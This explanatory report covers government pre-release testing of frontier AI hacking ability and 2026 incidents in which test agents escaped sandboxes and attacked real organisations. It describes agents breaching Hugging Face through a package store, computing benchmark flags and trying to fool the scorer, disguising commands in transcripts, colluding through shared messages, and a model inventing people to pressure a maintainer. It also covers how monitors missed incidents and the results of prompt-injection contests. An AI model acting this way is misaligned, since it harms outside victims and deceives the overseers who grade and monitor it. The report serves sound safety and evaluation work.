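| Make the "determination" | The director of the NSA, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, CISA's director and others |
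| Choose the trusted partners | The government and the developer together |

The NSA, part of the Defense Department, spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems, while CISA protects its civilian ones. NIST has only an advisory role, although Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* lists it among the builders of the benchmark. The order does not mention CAISI.

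The order is unclear about what the NSA's director determines. It first tells the agencies to "determine the threshold" and then gives "such a determination" to the director. Read literally, this means the director sets the threshold, but it could also mean the director decides which models are above it. A later clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a model is covered but doesn't name an agency.

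#### Thirty days before the partners

A participating developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, organisations that get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. If a company plans to give these partners a model on 31 October, the government could start testing on 1 October. The public release might be weeks later. News reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release, which makes the government's head start over the public look shorter than it may be.

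An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, Tom's Hardware reports. Thirty days could be tight for long tests. GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's range Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so twelve such runs would take about 21 days if testers did them one after another. Testers can do several at once, but they also need time to read the transcripts and repeat runs that fail for technical reasons. The order sets no minimum, so a company could offer only a week.

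The order gives the government no new power to stop a release. It says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence or clearance. A company can therefore refuse to take part, or release a model that the government has found dangerous. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out, the criteria are narrow or the review is too short.

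In practice, companies may find it harder to refuse a test than the order's wording suggests. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration directed Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). A company that knows the government can do this has a reason to cooperate with a voluntary test.

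### What is known about the framework

The order allowed 60 days, until 1 August, to finish the tests and the voluntary framework for using them. On 3 August, the White House announced that it had met the deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework is not, but the White House declined to publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

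Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). He did not say which companies were taking part. Testing every model goes further than testing covered ones, but nobody can tell whether a model is above the threshold without testing it, so there is reason to test them all. Politico's sources, by contrast, described a review limited to American developers' top models, according to the news site Semafor. The government could still download and test Chinese open-weight models, but it would get no advance access to them.

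#### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It calls the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Berg, 2026, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). The group wants to know how companies are selected, on what terms they take part and what legal authority the reviews have, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*. A White House spokesperson replied that the government need not "broadcast" information "to everyone" just because it is unclassified.

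In September, the two sides agreed on a narrower request, but on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found. One of the records is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) recounts the refusal from the letter and index that Protect Democracy posted, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports it.

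The government withheld the framework under three exemptions, which cover classified information, information that another law protects, and privileged discussions within the government. The first is hard to reconcile with the White House's statement in August that the framework was not classified. Perhaps a few passages are classified, but the government also says it cannot release any part separately. The government may also have classified the document after August. A judge may have to settle the question.

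#### Other changes in the autumn

In September, AI companies promised the president, in a voluntary pact, that they would conduct internal evaluations and undergo external audits. He then created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it 120 days to make recommendations on cybersecurity and standards, among other subjects. Its advice should arrive in early 2027 and could change the framework. In October, Senators Cantwell and Rounds urged the administration to require federal safety standards and independent testing, including tests of whether models can escape from a sandbox, the closed environment they run in (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

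As of early December, the government does not appear to have named any covered model or published a result from the classified tests. Testing may be under way anyway, because the framework was designed to work without public announcements.

### How Britain and the EU do it

Britain's AISI keeps its tasks private but publishes many of its results, along with an outline of each range and the test conditions. The Zero Energy report, for example, mentions the router fault and the lack of a security team. Readers can't rerun the test, but these details let them judge how far to trust it.

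Publication also let another part of the government explain the result. Peter Haigh, a senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation today or get past a capable security team. But he urged organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days and to take old systems offline if they cannot monitor or update them properly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new, but the published result gave people outside government a reason to act on it sooner.

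British testing is voluntary too, so AISI has to stay on good terms with the companies it reports on. By contrast, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026. It can demand access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

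The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks, including cyber offence, the risk that a model could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator is available. They send a report to the AI Office and publish a summary if that is necessary to reduce the risks. The code lets companies choose the hacking test and the pass mark, so their reports to the AI Office may be no easier to compare than their own announcements.

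| | United States (classified process) | Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the hacking tests? | Government agencies | AISI | Mostly the companies |
| Are the tasks public? | No | Mostly not | Depends on the company |
| Are the results public? | No | Many of them | Summaries, where needed |
| Can the government require a test? | Not under the order | No | Yes |

The EU has the strongest powers of the three but no common test. Britain has a consistent set of tests but cannot demand access. The American process could apply the same tests to every developer that takes part, but outsiders would not see the scores.

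### The case for secrecy

Some of the reasons for keeping a hacking test secret are good. Published tasks leak into training data, and the usual worry is that this makes a model look more capable than it is. In a test for danger, that would lead the government to classify too many models as covered, which is a fairly safe mistake. A more serious problem is that a company could train its model to fail or refuse the tasks it knows about to avoid the label. The tasks and solutions should therefore stay private.

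Another good reason for secrecy is that tests can contain information useful to attackers. Publishing a test built on an unrepaired flaw would reveal the flaw to criminals, and publishing one that imitates a military network would reveal something about how that network works. Test results can also be too sensitive to publish. In June, an American official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems within hours, during tests with intelligence agencies.

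This case also shows a drawback of secrecy. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, had told a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". The anonymous official said that finding the vulnerabilities within hours did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The difference is large, because an attacker may be unable to reach a flaw or may need many more steps to make use of it. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, so the public has two incompatible accounts and cannot tell which is right. A short official statement of what the model achieved could have settled this without identifying any of the systems.

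In a Semafor column defending the framework, Reed Albergotti argues that its real use is to give the government early knowledge of what is coming, for both attack and defence, which the government would want to keep private anyway. He accepts that secrecy doesn't inspire confidence, and that nobody approves medicines or tests cars this way. But he thinks critics expect too much of the framework, because no test can yet certify a model as safe.

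Albergotti is probably right that the tests work better as a warning than as a certificate. But the government can get a head start by seeing a model early, without keeping the public ignorant once the model is on sale and attackers can try it themselves. Secrecy about the government's own plans to use a model for attacks is easier to defend. Those plans are also a reason to be careful about who runs the tests, because an agency that breaks into foreign networks may sometimes prefer to keep a flaw for its own use when repairing it would make everyone else safer. The order partly addresses this by setting up a separate clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the discovery and repair of flaws.

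Keeping everything within the government is also risky. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal systems would hold sensitive details about models and data on threats, making those systems an attractive target.

### Does one agency judge by its own standard?

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. She argues that without outside validation, nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch mistakes.

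The order only partly supports this, because the NSA has less exclusive control over the standard than Liu suggests. Three agencies build the tests together, and the director has to consult several officials before making the determination. If the determination concerns only the threshold, the order doesn't specify who applies that threshold to a particular model. But every agency involved belongs to the executive branch and answers to the president, so Liu's main point stands. If the Treasury or CISA disagreed with the NSA about a test, outsiders would probably never hear of it.

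Zero Energy shows why an outside check matters. AISI missed the router fault even though it had outside help with the design. If the classified tests contain a similar fault that lets models in too easily, the threshold might be set too high or too low, and the mistake would affect every later decision. An independent team or a reader of a published report might find the fault, but the order provides for neither independent review nor publication.

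### Outside assessors

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. These are private or university-run organisations that work for the government under long-term contracts. Her candidates include centres run by MITRE, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure buildings and experience with AI and cybersecurity, and because their contracts restrict outside work, they don't depend on money from the developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

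This would make technical mistakes easier to catch. The assessors could attack the test machines themselves, check that each task has a solution and look for shortcuts. They could also run the classified tests on an older model whose abilities are well known from public tests. If the model did far better or worse than expected, the classified tests might be flawed.

The research centres would be less independent of the government. The department that includes the NSA would choose them and already pays for much of their work, so they might hesitate to say publicly that the NSA had set a threshold badly. Liu accepts that another layer of assessment takes time and money but considers both manageable. The extra assessment would be hard to fit into a 30-day review of each model, but the assessors could check the tests in advance and leave the agencies to run them.

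Private evaluation firms don't answer to the Defense Department, but they usually need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. The Associated Press notes that Anthropic and OpenAI, which promote such firms, can limit the firms' access and do without their evaluations. Congress could reduce both kinds of dependence by giving an assessor its own budget and a legal right to see the models and the tests. Neither the order nor the companies' voluntary promises provide this.

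### Published methods and private tasks

A simpler reform would keep the tasks secret but publish how the tests work. The government could state the number and kinds of tasks, the token budget, the number of attempts, whether safeguards are off, how it counts a success and how uncertain the scores are. AISI already publishes much of this. These details would not help a criminal break into anything or let a model recall an answer.

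Whether to publish the threshold is harder to decide. If the government published an exact score, a developer might try to keep its models just below it. A description in words, like those the AI companies use for their own thresholds, would reveal less. A developer could still ask the government for the exact result on its own model, since the order allows agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

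NIST's AI Technology Evaluation is a partial precedent within the American government. Participation is voluntary, and NIST tests the systems on data that it does not release to their developers. NIST has long tested facial-recognition software in a similar way, using photographs the vendors can't see and publishing each vendor's results by name. NIST runs the vendors' software on its own computers, but AI companies usually keep their best models on their own servers. For a classified test, the government would need to run the model in a secure facility or trust the company to protect the test material sent to its servers.

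When tasks are private, outsiders still have to trust whoever runs the test. Publishing the method lets them notice a bad design, such as a token budget that is too small, but not a broken machine or a mistaken score. So publishing the method works best alongside outside assessors, who can see the tasks and report publicly whether the published description is accurate.

The government could also delay publication instead of ruling it out. AISI published its Zero Energy results about three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The NCSC estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months. If so, publishing three months after a release would still give defenders one to three months' notice before attackers could download a model of similar strength. The government could keep details of individual flaws secret for longer, until the vendors have fixed them.

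#### Choosing the trusted partners

The criteria for choosing trusted partners need secrecy less than any other part of the framework. Early access to a powerful model lets a bank or a power company find and repair its weaknesses before others can look for them. It may also be worth money, because a security firm could offer services that its competitors can't. The order gives the government a say in who gets early access but sets no criteria. Protect Democracy's request included the documents that identify the partners, and the government released none of them.

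Liu wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. For example, the criteria might admit operators of power grids above a certain size if they can show that they will keep the model secure. A list of the partners' names could help spies decide whom to attack, which is some reason to withhold it. But the criteria contain no test answers or attack methods, and unless they are published, a rejected applicant cannot tell whether the government turned it down for its poor security or for its politics.

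## Can the tests be run without harming outsiders?

A hacking test involves telling an agent to attack something. In 2026, agents in several tests attacked real organisations as well as the practice targets. Most of these cases came to light within a few weeks, partly because the first disclosure led another company to search its own records. In most cases, testers had left an internet connection open, by mistake or on purpose. In the most serious case, the agents broke out of an environment that had no direct internet connection.

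### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never intended to release on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. It ran both models without the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from a shared internal package store, which had flaws that nobody knew about.

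According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got through the store to the internet on 8 July. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material about their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke in by combining login details left exposed online with flaws in the company's systems. They ran code on 41 units of the system that processes datasets, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an account at a second company and a customer's application on the cloud service Modal.

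Some of the tasks were probably impossible, which gave the agents a reason to look for another way to pass. OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs. In May, agents were already leaving one another messages in the package store, and some used it to reach the internet. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they decided not to stop it. When the store crashed a week later, they found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

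Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and had already told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. On 19 July, a separate alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents. On 20 July, it found credentials in the agents' files that matched those stolen from Hugging Face. It published its first account the next day.

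### What the attack did to the measurement

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examine the agents' messages and transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR judged that these agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

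The agents hardly needed to steal answers, because within hours they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could calculate the right one for any task. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag not obtained through the intended flaw, so they looked for ways to fool that check. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had no such check, and a calculated flag would have counted as a success. Calculating flags is a worse problem than looking up solutions, because agents could also calculate any new flags generated the same way.

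The transcripts are less reliable too. In about 7% of those that METR evaluated, agents disguised some commands as others, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the final logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different logs or different runs. Trace review, one of the better defences against false scores, works only if the trace shows what the agent did.

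Testers also usually treat each attempt as independent, but these attempts were not independent. An agent that solved a task might have used tools and findings from hundreds of other agents. Its success would then be weak evidence of what one agent can do alone, and the usual formulas would overstate the score's precision.

The damage may extend to other tests. The agents copied private files from CyberGym, the benchmark of flaws in open-source programs, and put an encrypted copy of one archive on a public site. An agent also replaced OpenAI's stored copy of a CyberGym target with one it controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any run used the replacement, but if one had, the agent could have appeared to break into a machine that was set up to let it in.

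METR's account has its own limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR says nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

### The tests run by Irregular

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents across six of these runs. All six were capture-the-flag tests in environments that Irregular had built. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the connection open. Anthropic had also set no limits on where the models could look for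 the flag.

In four of the test runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

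Anthropic identified these incidents on 24 July and notified the victims on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything.

The first review missed a fourth incident. While preparing transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, after failing to find a way to abort its task. That brought the total to seven runs. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

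Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to behave as their developers intend. Its later assessment puts more blame on the models, which explained away evidence that the targets were real and were willing to risk harm to finish the task. To test this, Anthropic edited Mythos 5's transcript to make it less plausible that the targets were simulated, then let the model continue. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it carried on in most reruns.

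Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (7 August 2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Meta also compromised outside organisations in Irregular's tests. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its model exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of the fictional target. Meta confirmed that its tester mistakenly gave Muse Spark 1.1 internet access and that the model exploited a weakness at an unnamed company. The Information reported that the model had also altered the company's internal systems. Meta did not confirm this and had not released a full report, according to ComplexDiscovery.

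Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on the test whose invented name matched a real domain. Irregular ran it to find out whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company's database. It normally checks that its invented names are unused, but it missed this little-known domain. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

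Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. Irregular may be referring only to the cases with the matching name. Its post names no customers, so it neither confirms nor rules out a case involving Google. The Record notes that Irregular also doesn't give the total number of incidents.

### AISI's 122 runs

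AISI compared an existing range with a new one, using seven models. It left the internet connection on so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' classifiers. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations across 10 of the 122 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. Some of the actions had limited effects, but AISI found no resulting harm. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used.

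AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task look unsolvable by the intended route. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, since agents also went out of scope in some runs with correct instructions.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped the runs within an hour. The unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. AISI had no live monitoring of the agents' actions, so the team relied on general network monitoring. AISI published its account on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

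### Two rates that can't be compared

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. Anthropic's first review found incidents in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. The two figures measure different things, so they are not evidence that AISI's tests were 2,000 times as dangerous.

| | AISI | Anthropic's first review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | One comparison of two ranges | Many hacking evaluations |
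| Internet access | Deliberately on in every run | Thought possible, but live in an unknown number of runs |
| What counts | Actions outside the test's scope, including failed attempts | Unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems |
| Method of review | Automated scan and expert reading | Search by AI agents, which missed a fourth incident |

The number of runs with a live connection matters most. If 100 of Anthropic's runs had one, incidents occurred in 6% of the runs where they were possible; if 10,000 did, the figure is 0.06%. Anthropic and AISI also define incidents differently. The most serious attempts in AISI's count failed, so that count would probably be much lower under Anthropic's definition.

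AISI's 8% is an average over models with very different rates. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and two from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs (3%). The other models' 44 runs produced none. These percentages are uncertain because some agents built on what earlier ones had left online.

Controlled tests are better for comparing models. Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag task that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol went after these targets in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. One company's percentages can't be compared with the other's, and Anthropic is cautious about how well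 its simulations predict behaviour on real systems.

### Isolation and realism

Cutting off internet access would have prevented most of these incidents. Anthropic thinks its own would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, and AISI's agents could not have contacted a maintainer without a connection.

But real attackers use the internet, and Irregular argues that controlled access to it is sometimes critical in a test, because a scenario without it imitates an attack poorly. A low score from an isolated test may therefore be falsely reassuring.

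OpenAI's package store was a compromise between isolation and realism, and an agent escaped the test environment through it. A capable agent can attack any service that testers add to make a test more realistic. OpenAI now runs risky tests in stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network control, so a single flaw should not be enough for an agent to escape.

Testers can instead put the tools inside the sandbox beforehand, but they then have to guess which ones an agent will need. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy without internet access, partly with tools they had built or repaired themselves. An isolated test can therefore reveal a dangerous ability, but it is much less useful for showing that a model lacks one.

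Testers could also simulate the parts of the internet that an agent needs, but this may make it harder for a model to recognise the real internet if the sandbox fails. Anthropic's research model spent a long time checking its connection and wrongly concluded that it was on a complete copy of the internet. Anthropic now wants prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody has left a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and may lead the model to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

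If a test needs the internet, someone has to be able to stop it quickly. This is difficult because an agent in a hacking test is supposed to do suspicious things, so a monitor has to distinguish allowed targets from forbidden ones. Monitors can also be misled. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the old transcripts, the ones that read a model's reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The monitors that can block actions during a run caught such behaviour reliably.

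OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Such results are probably optimistic, since the companies already knew what they were looking for. An alert also helps only if people act on it, and in June OpenAI's staff let the run continue. Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

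### What testers stopped and changed

| Tester | Stopped | Resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ExploitGym, all use of the research model and its derivatives, and some training of its most advanced models | A large training run, on 28 August, while some smaller runs stayed on hold |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, its own hacking tests for a shorter time, and riskier training environments | Both kinds of test and most of the training, by 31 August |
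| AISI | All related evaluations and internal access to the most capable models | Tests of newer models, including those on Zero Energy |

Irregular disabled the affected test. It also plans to recheck fictional names before each run, in case someone has registered a matching domain since the last one.

AISI now requires a specific reason for giving agents internet access, and it is adding monitoring that can block actions during a run. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to isolate the models from the internet by default and to check the isolation before each evaluation. Testers should also have the model try to escape the test environment before the evaluation begins, under close supervision. Every prompt should state which targets and actions are allowed.

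AISI and Anthropic both want testers to confirm that each task has a solution. Misleading scores earlier seemed to be the main problem with broken tasks. The incidents suggest that these tasks also push agents towards outside targets, so the check is worth doing even when nobody plans to publish the results.

### No common rules yet

As of early December 2026, testers do not appear to have agreed on common rules for containing agents or reporting incidents. Anthropic's practices cover only the organisations that test its models, and Irregular has promised a white paper on best practice. The American government has not published its voluntary testing framework, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers either subject.

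Each organisation has therefore decided for itself what to disclose and when. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is an entry in an international register of AI incidents, but it does not replace a duty to report. Its text is AI-generated, and it places Anthropic's incidents between April and July, omitting the one in January.

METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, The Decoder reports. Investigators would find out which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether training had reinforced the behaviour. They would also judge whether the developer's remedies were likely to work. METR accepts that this could take months and suggests that investigators could publish the basic facts sooner through narrower inquiries.

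Reporting in two stages makes sense. Victims need to know quickly what an agent took, and other testers need to know which faults to look for. Explanations of why the model acted as it did can come in a second report, because early ones may be wrong, as Anthropic's change of mind shows.

The investigators still depend on the companies' cooperation, because a company can decline to invite them. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of the company's models. It says it knew its handling of the case might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR broad access for at least eight weeks, including to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

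## What does red-teaming together add?

Companies and governments also invite outsiders to help test models, often at hacker conventions or in online contests. People call much of this red-teaming, a word that covers at least three activities. In a safeguard contest, people try to make a model break its rules. In an expert assessment, specialists use a model against a target they have permission to attack, as when OpenAI's staff had GPT-6 Astra attack a browser. In an agent contest, AI agents compete with one another or with human teams on the same security challenges.

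Expert assessments and agent contests measure hacking ability, but safeguard contests don't, because a model whose safeguards fail at the first trick may still be unable to break into anything. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), a report from the hacker convention DEF CON by Georgetown University's CSET, found that attendees mostly used "AI red-teaming" to mean prompting a language model, while those with a security background still associated red-teaming with breaking into networks. CSET warns that neither kind of test can replace the other.

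### Contests against safeguards

In August 2023, 2,244 people at DEF CON in Las Vegas tested models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They sent more than 165,000 messages, or about 74 each, according to the organisers' press release (Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*). Contestants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks (*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*), so anyone who tried them all had less than two and a half minutes for each. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) explains that the organisers were looking for problems with the accuracy of information, privacy and harm to society, so the event reveals very little about the models' hacking ability.

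The 2024 event was smaller and stricter. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A flaw meant behaviour that contradicted the model card, which states what a model is for and how it should behave. Participants had to show that the model failed systematically, since almost any language model can be tricked once. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not submit only the failures.

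Participants submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available. The organisers had deliberately filled OLMo's model card with claims that no model could live up to, so these results don't show that OLMo is an especially bad model. Some reports also reflected a set-up mistake that left the filter for harmful requests more permissive than intended, which made jailbreaks easier.

The judges came from the model's developer and its safety partner, and they changed the rules during the event. On the first day, they added $50 prizes for interesting single prompts to the existing $500 prizes for systematic flaws. Participants then sent in so many jailbreaks that the judges stopped paying $50 for them that evening. One security engineer was frustrated at first, but the event taught him to demonstrate systematic failures, and he earned $2,350.

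Gray Swan, a company that runs online red-teaming contests, held a much larger one with UK AISI in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules in 44 simulated settings, for $171,800 in prizes. The agents ran on 22 models, and the organisers hid the models' names from participants. Automated judges assessed the attempts first, and experts from the institutes handled appeals.

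More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded. The paper's average success rate of 12.7% is higher because it counts sessions, which can each include several attempts. Attacks hidden in material the agent read, such as a web page, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. A successful attack could, for example, make an agent reveal another patient's medical records.

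The team then selected 4,700 successful attacks for a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. Nearly all the models broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. High rates were expected for models in the contest because the attacks had been chosen for their success there, but the attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not taken part. The team found little connection between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks, so a capability score is a poor substitute for testing a model's safeguards.

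### Agents against human teams

A single team testing a model may miss much of what it can do. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) cites a Meta benchmark where models succeeded in 5% of one type of task, until Google's Project Zero raised the success rate to 100% with simple changes to the agent. The paper proposes paying many teams to compete for the best result. Palisade Research, the research group where Petrov and Volkov work, tried this in March 2025 at two contests run by Hack The Box, a security training company.

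The contest "AI vs. Humans" had 20 challenges in cryptography and in working out what a program does without its source code. Palisade set the difficulty so that one of its older agents would solve about half. Four of the seven agents solved 19. One was CAI, whose makers had spent about 500 hours on it. An individual competitor had spent 17 hours on another, and a third was Claude Code, which Palisade had simply given a prompt for capture-the-flag challenges. The contest was therefore too easy to show whether the extra work had helped.

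A week later, some of the same agents entered Cyber Apocalypse, a larger and more varied contest.

| Agent | AI vs. Humans (403 teams) | Cyber Apocalypse (8,129 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 of 20, rank 20 | 20 of 62, rank 859 |
| Palisade's Claude Code agent | 19 of 20, rank 21 | 5 of 62, rank 2,496 |
| Palisade's older agent | 14 of 20, rank 66 | 2 of 62, rank 3,199 |

Palisade's Claude Code agent dropped so much mainly because its harness could not work with outside machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required. Anyone who saw only the first contest would have thought the agent was as good as CAI.

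The ranks depend heavily on who counts as a competitor. Petrov and Volkov say the best agent in Cyber Apocalypse outperformed 90% of humans, but more than half of the registered teams solved nothing. Among the 3,994 teams that solved at least one challenge, the agent's rank of 859 is only in the top 22%. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), by CAI's makers, says CAI was sixth overall in the first three hours of "AI vs. Humans", before they paused it. It finished 20th, probably because other teams went on to solve all 20 challenges. Teams that later matched its 19 solves could not have overtaken it, because the faster team ranks higher in a tie.

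Petrov and Volkov also estimate that agents could solve half of the challenges that take a typical participant about an hour. Hack The Box measures that time from when someone first opens a challenge. This is better than measuring from the start of the contest, but it still includes meals and sleep. Petrov and Volkov published the performance data from "AI vs. Humans", so others can check the ranking.

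An open contest can only test the agents that enter. Palisade invited nine companies that build automated hacking tools, and none accepted, although one uninvited company took part. Companies with good products may see little to gain and something to lose from a public ranking. A prize of a few thousand dollars is a cheap way to find out that a model can do more than its developer thought, but a poor result doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

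People can also enter contests with a model's help. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), researchers ran a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges and gave participants an AI assistant. This setup is closer to how many attackers would work than an agent on its own. But the score measures the combined performance of the person and the model. Measuring how much the assistant helped would require a similar group without it, as in RAND's trial.

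### The AI Cyber Challenge

The American defence research agency DARPA ran a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems worked for about 143 hours without human help, and each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models.

Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70, so early news reports may give lower percentages. In one place, DARPA's corrected announcement gives 68% as the share of identified flaws that teams patched, but that is the share of all 63 planted flaws, and the teams patched 80% of the 54 they found.

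The contest measured defence more than attack. Repairing a flaw earned up to six points, while an input that triggered it, usually by crashing the program, earned at most two. Teams also got points for checking warnings from other software and for correctly matching flaws with repairs.

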